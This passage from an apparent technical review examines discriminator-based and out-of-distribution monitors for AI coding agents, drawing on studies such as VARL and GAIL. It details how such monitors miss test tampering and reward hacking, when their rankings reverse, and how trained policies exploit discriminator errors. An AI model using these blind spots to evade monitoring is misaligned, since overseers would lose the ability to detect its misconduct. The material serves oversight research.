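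A discriminator can help clean the trusted set. Ghaleb removed the explicit signs of AI authorship, trained a classifier on the remaining text, and scored each human pull request with a version that had not trained on it. Of those that scored above 0.9 for agent authorship, 39% had originally contained the removed signs, compared with 5% of all the human pull requests. Developers could have people inspect the highest-scoring trusted sessions before using the set. Deleting them automatically would also remove unusual human work, and the monitor would then treat that kind of work as suspicious.

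Records from before 2022 avoid the problem almost entirely. But coding records from that period use older libraries and tools, which gives the discriminator another way to distinguish trusted examples from model behaviour.

### An older or smaller model

A trusted model can attempt every task that the policy attempts, with the same prompts, tools and output format, and this takes only computing time. Polynomaly, an anomaly-detection benchmark by Pan and colleagues, similarly used a small trusted policy.

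Results from Sun and colleagues suggest choosing a trusted model from the same family as the policy, since it is much harder to tell from the policy than a model from another company. Shared training data may make models even harder to tell apart than shared ancestry does. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which come from different companies, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, with guessing at 50%. In a second experiment, they trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's, and the classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

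A developer could in principle use this to bring a trusted model's style closer to the policy's by fine-tuning the trusted model on some of the policy's harmless output. Someone would have to check that output first and vet the model again afterwards, since a model that picks up style from its training data can also pick up misconduct.

Contamination here means faults that the two models share. If a company trained both against the same flawed tests, both may have learned to tamper with tests. If they tamper equally often, the ratio for tampering is 1 and the monitor cannot detect it. If the older model tampers more often, tampering makes a session look more trustworthy, which is the reversal that Metodiev and colleagues' formula predicts. A good record in past use is weak protection against this, because the record includes only the faults that earlier monitoring caught.

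### Audited sessions of the same policy

Sun and colleagues could barely distinguish replies from one model under different sampling settings. Audited sessions should therefore roughly satisfy the theorem's assumption that the policy's harmless behaviour matches the trusted data. But developers can still spoil the match by how they select sessions. If auditors prefer short sessions because they are quicker to read, the discriminator will learn to treat long sessions as suspicious. A random sample from the same weeks and mix of tasks avoids this.

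Misconduct that auditors miss ends up in the trusted set. If they miss a share m of some kind of misconduct, it appears in the trusted data about m times as often as in live traffic, so the ratio of its live frequency to its trusted frequency is about 1/m. Tampering that auditors catch nine times in ten has a ratio of 10. If they catch only half of it, the ratio is 2, and any harmless behaviour that has more than doubled in frequency since the audit will rank above it. Misconduct they never recognise has a ratio of 1, so it does not stand out at all. The monitor can extend the auditors' judgement to sessions they had no time to read, but it cannot correct that judgement.

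If harm is so rare that auditing 10,000 random sessions removes only one on average, the discriminator will learn almost nothing but noise. At the 1.9% rate of monitor evasion in SWE-chat, perfect auditors would remove about 190 sessions, which is more useful. Those sessions are also labelled examples of harm, so the company could train an ordinary misconduct classifier on them and should compare the two approaches. Auditing all 10,000 sessions at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, or a year's work for one person.

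### Removing shortcuts

A shortcut feature separates the two sources in the training data but has nothing to do with conduct. Żołna and colleagues explain why such features cause more trouble as a policy improves. Early in training, the discriminator can easily tell a robot that cannot lift a block from an expert who can. Once the robot lifts the block properly, only irrelevant differences remain, and the discriminator comes to depend on them. A monitor for a well-behaved policy has this problem from the start.

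Sun and colleagues matched the prompts, and their classifier still reached 97.1% accuracy. When they also matched the format, by asking four models for plain text without lists or bold type, accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4%. Matching the projects also helps somewhat. When Ghaleb used only repositories that contained both human and agent work, and tested on repositories the classifier had not seen, the F1 score from titles and descriptions fell from 0.85 to 0.81.

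Labels that a tool adds to its own output are easier to remove, provided developers do it early enough. In an earlier paper, *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) told the five agents apart with an F1 score of 0.97. The most informative feature was the share of commit messages that ran over several lines, and Ghaleb concluded that OpenAI's Codex writes especially detailed messages. *AgenTag* reversed that conclusion, finding that Codex's messages are unusually short and that some other agents had long ones largely because their tools append a line of credit. For GitHub Copilot, the multi-line share fell from 55% to 2% once Ghaleb deleted these lines. Developers should therefore strip them before computing any features, even innocuous-looking ones such as message length.

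Żołna and colleagues developed a remedy for shortcuts that nobody has identified in advance. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm had to lift a red block with two other blocks nearby. The ordinary discriminator saw camera images and achieved perfect accuracy by memorising where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. On 25 new demonstrations by people, its scores fell below 0.5, so it classified expert behaviour as the robot's. A monitor with this fault would flag trusted engineers when they started a new project.

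The remedy adds two constraining sets, one from the expert and one from the robot, that differ only in irrelevant ways.

1. Take the first 10 images of every expert and robot episode as the constraining sets. Nothing relevant to the task has happened yet, so whatever separates these images must be a shortcut.
2. Compute G, the usual cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, on an ordinary batch of expert and robot images. Training pushes G up.
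3. Measure the discriminator's accuracy on a batch from the constraining sets.
4. If that accuracy is ½ or higher, subtract the constraining batch's own G from the objective, so that training pushes the discriminator to unlearn whatever separated the two sets. If accuracy is below ½, subtract nothing.

The discriminator therefore maximises

G(ordinary batch) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · G(constraining batch),

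where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

On the task with the extra blocks, robots that learned from this discriminator earned a reward of about 180 out of 200. The closest comparison method, which lacked only the constraining sets, earned about 30. Both methods used randomly distorted images to prevent memorisation, and without the distortion their rewards fell to about 10 and 5 respectively. The new discriminator also gave similar scores to old and new demonstrations, which is the result most relevant to monitoring. Żołna and colleagues did not test whether the discriminator could detect misconduct.

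For a coding agent, the constraining sets could come from the opening of each session, when both the engineer and the agent read the bug report and list the files. The monitor would have a lot to unlearn, because Sun and colleagues' classifier identified the source about half the time from the first token of a reply. Developers must be confident that the openings contain no evidence of harm, because if a scheming agent began by checking whether anyone was watching, this training would teach the monitor to ignore the check.

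Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, rely on variety in the data instead. Their method needs examples from several settings, such as different experts, and favours features that predict the source equally well in all of them. For each setting e with loss Lₑ, the discriminator minimises

Lₑ(D) + λ · [dLₑ(w·D)/dw at w = 1]².

The dummy factor w multiplies the discriminator's output. If a larger or smaller w would reduce the loss in some setting, the discriminator is over- or under-confident there, which suggests that it relies on something specific to other settings. The squared term penalises this, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

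The results were uneven. Under one learning algorithm, the penalty raised the average reward of standard adversarial imitation in each of four simulated walking tasks, though results varied widely between runs. The largest gain was from 2,163 to 4,291 and the smallest was from 3,080 to 3,316. On a simple navigation task, the version without the penalty sometimes beat every version with it. Like the experiments on constraining sets, these measured how well the policy learned and did not directly test monitoring.

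A coding company could treat each engineering team as a setting. The penalty would then discourage the discriminator from relying on one team's habit of writing short comments, but it would still allow the discriminator to use differences that hold for every team. For example, if all engineers make typing errors and the agent makes none, the discriminator could still use flawless spelling to identify the agent, because it predicts the agent equally well in every team.

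### When the policy is better than its demonstrators

Some of the differences that remain after these remedies are improvements. Suppose engineers find the real cause of a difficult bug in 2% of sessions and the agent finds it in 60%, a ratio of 30. If the engineers tamper with the tests in 0.1% of sessions and the agent does so in 1%, the ratio is only 10. The monitor will therefore rank the agent's best work as more suspicious than its misconduct. The problem grows with each upgrade of the agent if the demonstrations stay the same.

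Nobody appears to have directly tested whether quality of execution affects a provenance discriminator's score. The nearest controlled evidence comes from Park and colleagues, who compared detectors' output on academic papers before and after a professional editor improved the English. Author and content stayed the same, so any change in output came from the better writing. One detector's false-positive rate rose from 25% to 32%, while another's fell from 17% to 8%. Quality of execution can therefore raise or lower a provenance score, depending on the detector.

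A model may be able to outperform the trusted examples in some ways without being flagged by the monitor. Several of Żołna and colleagues' robots outperformed the human experts even though they were trained with a discriminator that rewarded them for resembling those experts. The discriminator judged single images, and a robot that lifts a block sooner produces more of the images that the experts also produced. An agent that reaches a familiar solution faster could pass in the same way if the monitor ignores timing, but not an agent that finds a new kind of solution.

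Developers can reduce the problem by comparing the agent's successful sessions with the engineers' successful sessions. If success means passing the tests, a session in which the agent tampered with the tests will count as a success, and it will be easier to spot among honest fixes. This comparison works only for tasks that the engineers can sometimes solve. For harder tasks, audited sessions of the policy are the only one of the three sources sure to contain good solutions, and the auditors must be able to recognise a good solution that they could not have found themselves.

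The right source therefore depends on what the company wants from the monitor. The choices below apply when developers have already matched prompts, tools and formats.

| Use | Human demonstrations | Older or smaller model | Audited sessions of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a day's sessions for review | Poor: style outweighs conduct | Workable if it shares the policy's family and training data | Best, though rare harm needs very large samples |
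| Checking an updated policy before release | Poor, for the same reason | Best: the previous version can repeat every task | Possible only once auditors have read enough of the new version's sessions |
| Finding a bad habit common to a model family | Best, if the people lack the habit and the inputs exclude most style | Poor: the ratio stays near 1 | Poor if auditors overlook the habit |
| Watching a few defined actions, such as deleting tests | Good: style has little room to enter | Good, unless the model shares the fault | Good, if auditors check for those actions |
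| Monitoring tasks at which the policy beats people | Poor: good solutions look anomalous | Poor if the older model fails at them too | Best, if auditors can judge the solutions |

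## Training the discriminator, alone or against the policy

Developers who have chosen their trusted demonstrations can get a discriminator in two ways. They can finish training the policy, record a large sample of its sessions, and fit a classifier once to tell those sessions from the demonstrations. Or, if they trained the policy by adversarial imitation, they can reuse the discriminator from that training. Reuse takes less work, but the reused discriminator is usually the worse monitor because the policy was trained to score well on it.

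To fit a classifier once, the developers follow the steps already described, from matched tasks to a frozen discriminator. They also hold out some sessions from each source and stop training when the loss on those sessions stops falling. The score applies to the policy version they are about to deploy and goes out of date when they change the policy.

### The adversarial loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, set out to train a policy from recordings of an expert, with no reward signal and no chance to ask the expert for more. Their method compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it visits each situation s and takes each action a there, with later steps counting for less:

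ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ Pr(the situation at step t is s), summed over steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and γ is a discount factor below 1. Each occupancy measure corresponds to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure has copied the expert's policy.

The training loop has four steps, which repeat until the developers stop it.

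1. Run the current policy and record its situations and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly so that it better separates these from the expert's situations and actions.
3. Score the policy's recorded behaviour with the adjusted discriminator.
4. Adjust the policy so that it more often takes actions that lead to expert-like scores, with a limit on how far it can change at once.

As in the earlier formulas, D here is the probability that the behaviour came from the trusted source. The original paper uses the opposite convention, so a high D there means that the behaviour came from the policy. The discriminator minimises the same cross-entropy loss as before, applied to single steps. The policy tries to make that loss large, and its reward at each step is −log(1 − D(s, a)), which is about 0.7 when D is 0.5 and 2.3 when D is 0.9. An optional term rewards the policy for keeping its choices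 varied. On simulated walking and running tasks, policies trained this way almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance.

Two features of this design limit its use for monitoring. The discriminator scores one step at a time, so a coding agent's deletion of a failing test and its later message to the user would get separate scores. Combining these scores can rank sessions incorrectly, as in the earlier example with two commands per session. Ho and Ermon also describe the discriminator as a "local cost function". It only has to provide a direction for changing the current policy, whereas a monitor has to score whatever the policy might do after deployment.

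More recent versions for language models score whole answers. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat. The discriminator learned to score GPT-5-Chat's reply to a prompt above the small model's, and its score was the small model's reward. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduced a related method, RARO. Its critic receives an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, reasons about them, and either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie.

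In both methods the critic replaces a verifier, an automatic check of correctness such as a test suite. On an arithmetic puzzle, a model solved 54.4% of problems after training with RARO, 57.7% after training with a real verifier, and 40.7% after learning to reproduce the expert's answers. When the experts are reliably right, learning to recognise their answers can provide almost as much guidance as checking correctness.

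### Why the final discriminator is a poor monitor

If imitation succeeds completely, the discriminator always outputs 0.5, an equilibrium that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes. Cai and colleagues let their critic compare pairs and declare ties, partly to keep it from degenerating to random guessing at this equilibrium.

At an exact equilibrium, the policy would misbehave only as often as the trusted source does, so there would be no extra misconduct to detect. But the equilibrium holds only for the training tasks. The policy may behave differently on new tasks in deployment, and a discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere cannot rank the new behaviour.

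Real training runs can stop far from this point. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) tracked the discriminator in a run of Chi and colleagues' method. Over 748 updates, it picked out GPT-5's reply from a pair 89% of the time on average. A discriminator left over from training may therefore still separate the sources well, though much of that accuracy could reflect style, which easily identifies a language model.

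Another problem is that the final discriminator has trained mainly on outputs from recent versions of the policy. Ma and colleagues point out that the ideal score depends on a density ratio, so it changes with the policy outputs in the training data. In one of their illustrations, a policy shifts from giving false answers to refusing to answer. The discriminator then gets little further training on false answers, although the policy may give them again.

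Suppose an early version of the coding agent tampers with tests in 5% of sessions, compared with 0.1% for the vetted engineers. The ratio is 50, so an ideal discriminator gives tampering a suspicion score of 0.98. By the end of training, the agent tampers in 0.1% of sessions, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.5. If an unusual task causes the agent to tamper more often again after deployment, the final discriminator's score gives no reason to flag it. Cai and colleagues saw a similar problem during training, when their policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies for fooling the critic.

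The policy has also learned to exploit the discriminator's mistakes, because each update moves it towards behaviour that scores well, whether or not the score is correct. Behaviour that the discriminator wrongly rates as trusted will therefore be more common in this policy than in one that never trained against the discriminator.

Chi and colleagues first trained a small model on GPT-5-Chat's replies, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its output for two epochs (passes through the data). They then froze the discriminator and resumed training the small model, using the discriminator's score as the reward. After about 300 training steps, the model was writing replies of up to 1,300 tokens that were quite unlike GPT-5-Chat's. When they instead kept updating the discriminator alongside the model, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

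The frozen discriminator in this experiment was a classifier fitted once on stored data, the first of the two procedures. It failed because the model was then trained against it. Developers who fit a discriminator only once should therefore keep its score out of the policy's reward.

### Replay, saved copies and a held-out discriminator

Developers can reduce forgetting by storing the outputs of earlier policies and continuing to train the discriminator on them. Ma and colleagues drew half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 stored comparisons. In one training run with the pool, the standard deviation of the discriminator's accuracy was 0.068 instead of 0.087, and accuracy fell below chance at only one update, compared with six without the pool. The pool went back only 16 updates, so it could not have kept examples of a habit that the policy dropped early in training.

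RARO stores every past answer and draws half of the critic's examples from this store. Without the store, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on maths problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. Like the other results of this kind, this drop measures how well the policy learned and is little evidence of how well the critic would detect a fault that returned.

In the tampering example, an even mixture of sessions from the early and final versions would contain tampering at a rate of 2.55%. The ratio would be 25.5 and the suspicion score 0.96, so the discriminator would still flag a relapse. But the mixture makes new misconduct harder to find. If only the final version commits some harmful act, at ten times the engineers' rate, the mixture halves the act's ratio from 10 to 5. A harmless habit with a ratio of 8 in both versions would then rank above it. Developers with the resources could train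 one discriminator on the mixture and another on the final version alone.

The company could also save copies of the discriminator during training and run several at deployment. Cai and colleagues warn that a critic may give high scores to very different answers at different training steps, so the copies will often disagree. If the company flags a session whenever any of ten copies does, and each copy has a 1% false-positive rate, the combined rate could be as high as 10%. The policy has also trained against each copy at some point.

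A better option is to train a new discriminator once the policy is finished and never use its score as a reward. This held-out discriminator is trained by applying the first procedure to the final policy, and developers can add stored sessions from earlier versions. It may still share mistakes with the discriminator used in training, especially if both start from the same model and use the same demonstrations, so a policy that learned to fool one could also fool the other. Starting from a different model or using different inputs should reduce the shared mistakes, though none of these experiments measured by how much.

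A result from RARO suggests that a critic can still be useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the trained policy generate 16 answers to each maths problem, then used the critic to choose between them in a knockout tournament. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The critic could therefore rank the policy's own outputs, which is close to what a monitor must do.

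However, the critic ranked answers to the same problem by correctness, while a monitor must rank sessions on different tasks by how likely they are to be harmful. The critic can also work through the maths itself, so some of the gain may have come from checking the answers rather than recognising an expert. A model trained with a verifier improved at a similar rate under the same tournament strategy.

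### VARL and reward hacking

The strongest evidence that a provenance discriminator can act against misconduct comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*. Their method, VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), keeps the verifier and adds a discriminator. For a task x and an output y, the reward is

1[y passes the verifier] × D(φ(y), x),

where the bracket equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, φ is the feature map, and D is the discriminator's probability that the output came from the demonstrations. An output that passes but looks nothing like a demonstration earns almost nothing, and one that fails earns nothing at all.

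Damani and colleagues chose the plain probability D because it stays between 0 and 1. The log-odds, log(D/(1 − D)), would have given a negative reward to a correct answer that looked machine-made, which is worse than the zero for a wrong answer. They train the discriminator only on outputs that pass the verifier, since its score has no effect on the others. Half of the policy outputs it trains on are recent, and the other half are a random sample from the whole run.

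The researchers tested the method against reward hacking on Countdown-Code, in which a model must combine three or four whole numbers to reach a target. The model receives an empty solution file and a test file. It is supposed to return the completed solution and the unchanged test file, but it can also pass by editing the test. The training reward runs the returned solution against the returned test. The researchers also ran each solution against the original test and measured hacking as the gap between the two pass rates.

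The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained reward hacking. The policy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first trained to reproduce these demonstrations. The feature map passed only the two returned files to the discriminator, leaving out the model's reasoning.

| Training after the first stage | Reward hacking | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier alone, or with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | Above 96% at all three penalty strengths, one of them zero | Collapsed as the model stopped doing the arithmetic |
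| Discriminator alone | Little | No meaningful gain |
| VARL | 1% | Rose from 20% to 60% |

VARL's true accuracy was close to that of a model trained directly on the original test. The penalty in the first row is a KL penalty, which penalises the policy for each token that was unlikely under the starting model. Damani and colleagues suggest that it failed because a hacked output can share most of its tokens and local patterns with an honest one. The discriminator scores the whole output, so a small but revealing edit can determine the result. A monitor that averages how surprising each token is might miss such an edit, because most of the tokens would match those of an honest output.

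Adding the discriminator's score to the verifier's reward, instead of multiplying the two, still gave hacked solutions credit for passing and led to worse performance on Countdown-Code. On a bug-fixing task, the two methods performed similarly.

Hacking rose briefly around training step 30, then fell to nearly zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to attribute them to the model, which lowered their reward. Their explanation fits the density ratio. A simple example is an ideal discriminator that can see only whether a passing output is a hack, when hacks make up 10% of the demonstrations.

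| Hacks among the policy's passing outputs | D for a hack | D for an honest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.6% | 0.86 | 0.48 |

The last row roughly matches the end of the VARL run, with 1% of outputs hacked and 60% honestly correct. By then hacks are rarer in the policy's outputs than in the demonstrations, so an ideal discriminator trained on its current outputs would rate hacks as more trustworthy than honest solutions. Metodiev and colleagues' formula predicts this reversal. A company that kept this discriminator as a monitor would send honest solutions to reviewers ahead of hacks.

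The real discriminator must have differed from this ideal one, which would have stopped discouraging hacks once their share fell to 10%. This may be partly because the training data included a random sample of past outputs, which would have contained some hacks from the burst. The policy's hacks may also have looked different from o4-mini's. The experiment measured how often the policy hacked, not how many hacks the discriminator could detect, so it can't show whether either explanation is correct.

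VARL tests a continually retrained discriminator as a training signal, so its success does not show that a frozen discriminator would work as a deployment monitor. During training, the burst of hacking supplied the examples the discriminator needed, and the next policy updates corrected the behaviour. A frozen monitor gets no such examples. Even with retraining, at the coding company's rate of one harmful session in 10,000, misconduct may never become common enough for the discriminator to learn from it. Countdown-Code is also an easy case for detection because comparing the returned test file with the original would expose any edit, although the discriminator had the advantage of not needing to be told to check that file.

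The bug-fixing experiment shows more clearly what a discriminator learns by itself. Damani and colleagues used 22,000 faulty Python programs with human fixes. Training with the verifier alone made the model rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept the edits about as small as the human ones. Training with the discriminator alone also produced small edits but did not improve accuracy. Although all the demonstrations were real fixes, the discriminator mostly rewarded resemblance to a human fix. As a monitor, it would probably let through a small, tidy patch that did not work.

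The third task was story writing, where the verifier was a language model that compared each story with a human one. VARL raised the model's win rate in these comparisons from 2% to 22%. In one version, the discriminator read the full stories and relied heavily on their length. The policy responded by varying the length of its stories widely during training.

Damani and colleagues removed this shortcut with a feature map. Another language model wrote a compressed description of each story's plot, style and tone, and the discriminator received only the description. Training became more stable and the verifier's reward increased. A coding company could similarly give its discriminator a summary of which files the agent changed, which tests it ran and what it told the user. This approach requires developers to decide in advance what to keep, whereas constraining sets target differences that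 nobody has identified.

Damani and colleagues also updated the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest outputs was below 80%, so that it would not become too strong for the policy to learn from. Doing this would weaken a monitor, because its developers would want the most accurate discriminator they could train, as long as the accuracy did not come from shortcuts.

### Inspecting the discriminator itself

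Most research on adversarial imitation judges a discriminator by the policy it helps to train. Two small studies also examined the discriminator's own scores.

In *Limitation Learning*, Kasmanoff and Zalkikar (2025) trained a simple dialogue model on film scripts using generative adversarial imitation learning. Each line was at most five tokens long, and the vocabulary had 1,929 tokens. They then had the discriminator score random five-token sequences as replies. Most scored low, but a few nonsensical ones scored as high as expert dialogue.

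The policy's replies give some clues about why. Those with the highest scores often combined words with a question mark, while a reply to "turn around!" that contained only question marks got one of the lowest. Kasmanoff and Zalkikar conclude that the discriminator gave higher scores to replies with words and punctuation. That would be enough to separate many real replies from the policy's failures, but a random string can contain both too.

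The study suggests using high-scoring nonsense to find a dialogue model's weaknesses before release. The same result suggests that a monitor could miss behaviour it should flag. Behaviour absent from both samples, such as random strings, can get almost any score. The model was tiny by current standards and the study tested for nonsense rather than harm, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how often it would in a modern system.

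In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) studied a robot version of Klask, a table game in which two players steer magnetic pegs to knock a ball into each other's goal. They took recorded expert play, changed only the distance between the peg and the ball, and scored each version with a trained discriminator. The score fell steadily as the distance grew, with a perfect rank correlation. Staying near the ball is a sensible part of expert play, and no one had programmed the discriminator to check for it.

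The policy trained with this discriminator still played badly, drifting towards the centre of the board. The discriminator's output varied only between 0.50 and 0.52 across all distances, which gave the policy little incentive to move closer to the ball. Sohm and colleagues caution that this may not be the cause of the poor play. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 metres per second, while the policy chose the maximum of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator may have been telling expert and policy apart by speed alone.

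The discriminator's overall accuracy was only 55% to 60%. If it received the speeds unscaled, an ideal classifier could have separated the sources almost perfectly, so the discriminator's outputs near 0.5 did not show that the policy had matched the expert. Sohm and colleagues had also stopped updating the discriminator whenever its accuracy on the policy's behaviour rose above 75%. Developers who see scores clustered around 0.5 therefore need to check whether the policy resembles the trusted source or the discriminator is weak. One check is to train a new classifier on the same data without limiting its accuracy.

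A narrow range of scores is less of a problem for a monitor than for training, because reviewers need only the order of the sessions. A company could set its threshold at 0.51 if every session scoring below that deserved attention. But when a sensible feature moves the score by only 0.02, any shortcut with a larger effect will dominate the ranking.

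## Detectors trained on trusted behaviour only

A discriminator needs a sample of the policy's behaviour. It learns the policy's harmless habits from that sample, which goes out of date when the policy changes. Developers can avoid both problems by modelling the trusted sessions alone and flagging any live session that fits the model badly. Such detectors have caught most robot failures on narrow tasks. On more varied data, they often rate inputs from other sources as normal. One reason is that they too compare the trusted data with something else, which their designers usually did not choose deliberately.

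### Three scores and what they assume

If the coding company has recordings of its vetted engineers but none yet of the agent, it could compute any of three suspicion scores for a session x.

| Score | Formula | Assumption about harm |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −log T̂(x) | The trusted source would rarely produce a harmful session |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | (e(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ) | Harm shifts features that hardly vary among trusted sessions |
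| Uncertainty | 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x) | A model trained on trusted work is unsure what to predict in a harmful session |

The likelihood score comes from T̂(x), a generative model's learned estimate of how probable session x is under the trusted source. For text, the score is a sum with one term per token, so long sessions tend to look more suspicious than short ones.

The distance score uses a neural network's features, e(x), which are the numbers the network computes just before its output. Their average over trusted sessions is μ, and the matrix Σ describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to departures from μ in directions where trusted sessions vary little.

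For the uncertainty score, developers train a classifier on trusted data to predict some label k, such as the type of task or the engineer's next command. The classifier gives label k the probability pₖ(x). Developers can also train several classifiers and split their uncertainty into two parts, where H is the entropy of a prediction:

H(average prediction) = average H of the single predictions + disagreement.

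The first part is high when the case itself is ambiguous. Disagreement reflects a lack of training data, so many researchers consider it the better sign that an input differs from that data.

All three scores can miss misconduct that also occurs in the trusted sessions.

### Foreign data with a high likelihood

Likelihood can be higher for foreign data than for data like the training set, even though it seems the most natural of the three scores. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers. All three types of model they tried assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the animals and vehicles.

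One of the models averaged 2.39 bits per dimension on house numbers and 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 photographs, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per image. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that nothing had gone wrong with the models. In their example, the trusted data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the foreign data follow a narrower curve with the same mean and variance ε². A perfect model of the trusted data gives these average log-likelihoods:

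- trusted data: −½ log 2π − ½
- foreign data: −½ log 2π − ε²/2

The foreign data score higher whenever ε is below 1, because they lie near the peak of the trusted curve. Nalisnick and colleagues had explained the house-number result similarly: those images have roughly the same average as CIFAR-10 but vary less.

A coding agent could produce the same effect by doing very little. If it runs two routine commands and reports success, every token may be highly predictable, even though no engineer would have stopped there.

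A more accurate generative model would not necessarily help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which trusted data come from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data from an equally wide curve centred on 2. The best model of the trusted data is centred on 0, so its likelihood score is the same at −2 and +2, and its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left reaches 0.92, because its suspicion score rises steadily from left to right, as the true density ratio does.

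The same conflict appeared in real image features. Li and colleagues took a reasonable model of the trusted features and gradually replaced its estimated covariance with a generic one. At each step, the model fitted the trusted data less well but detected foreign images better.

### Familiar features and confident mistakes

Li and colleagues make a broader argument about distance and uncertainty scores. A classifier trained only on trusted classes learns the features that separate those classes from one another, but its training does not require it to learn what separates them from anything else.

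In one experiment, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. When the network was then shown dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the trusted classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

A better distance formula could fix only part of this. To estimate how much, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both trusted and foreign images, although a real detector would have no foreign images to train on. They treated the classifier's remaining error as the minimum for any method using those features. On a test where the foreign images were similar to the trusted ones, this minimum was still over 5% for the largest network, which had been trained on internet-scale data.

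Irrelevant features also weakened detection. When the researchers kept only the directions that best separated trusted from foreign images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions differed between foreign datasets, and choosing them for one dataset could make detection worse on another. A company with only its engineers' sessions has the same difficulty, because it can't tell from those sessions whether comment length or the number of deleted tests should count for more.

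Uncertainty scores wrongly flagged some trusted photographs that showed several objects, because the classifier was unsure which label to give them. They also missed many foreign images, which the classifier labelled confidently. Across 14 image models, common uncertainty scores accepted more than 60% of foreign images on average, at thresholds that accepted 95% of trusted ones.

The results on text were worse. Li and colleagues used a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and tested it on two other datasets of sentence pairs. At the same 95% setting, it accepted over 95% of the pairs from one dataset and over 92% from the other, compared with the 95% that guessing would accept.

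Detectors that rely on disagreement between models can get worse with more trusted data. The extra data reduces uncertainty about the models' parameters, so the models disagree less, even on inputs unlike the trusted data. In a small experiment with three classes, detection worsened as the training set grew. A company that collected more demonstrations could therefore weaken such a monitor.

These experiments mostly used image classifiers, and a monitor built on a large language model would have richer features. Li and colleagues found that larger models and broader training data help. Even then, the best detectors still performed much worse than the classifier whose training included foreign examples, largely because they could not identify the relevant features.

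### The hidden comparison with outliers

Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. To do that, developers need to assume something about the other distribution, and *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that many detectors already include such an assumption.

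Take a discriminator trained to separate trusted data from uniform noise, in which every possible input is equally likely. With λ noise examples for each trusted one, and the noise density scaled to 1, the ideal score is

D(x) = T(x) / (T(x) + λ).

This value rises whenever T(x) rises, so it ranks inputs exactly as likelihood does. A perfect likelihood detector for coding sessions is therefore equivalent to a classifier that distinguishes engineers' work from random strings. Such a classifier could succeed without learning anything about test tampering.

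Zhang and Wischik extend the idea to uncertainty. They show that flagging inputs with high-entropy predictions is equivalent to comparing the trusted data with outliers whose density is proportional to exp(H(x)) · T(x), where H(x) is the entropy of the prediction and T(x) is the density of the trusted data. This outlier distribution is the trusted distribution weighted towards inputs with ambiguous labels.

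Developers can instead choose outliers explicitly, known as auxiliary outliers, and train on them. One method adds a "background" class to an ordinary classifier and puts all the outliers in it. Another, energy-based detection, trains the classifier so that a score computed from its raw outputs is low on trusted data and high on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that, with ideal training, both methods can rank inputs in the same order as a binary discriminator between the trusted data and the chosen outliers.

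A third method, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to spread its prediction evenly over all K trusted classes whenever it sees an outlier. Its ideal confidence score is

D(x) · [maxₖ pₖ(x) − 1/K] + 1/K,

where pₖ(x) is now the label probability for trusted data. This mixes the discriminator's output with the classifier's confidence, so its ranking can differ from the discriminator's.

Bitterwolf and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as trusted data and a large, varied collection of photographs as outliers. The table gives the share of foreign images that passed as trusted when 95% of trusted images passed. CIFAR-100 contains photographs in the same style as CIFAR-10's but of different things.

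| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Average over seven foreign sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's uncertainty, no outliers | 47.9% | 60.4% | 53.0% |
| Binary discriminator, sharing a network with the classifier | 4.7% | 77.5% | 19.6% |
| Background class | 2.4% | 72.0% | 18.8% |
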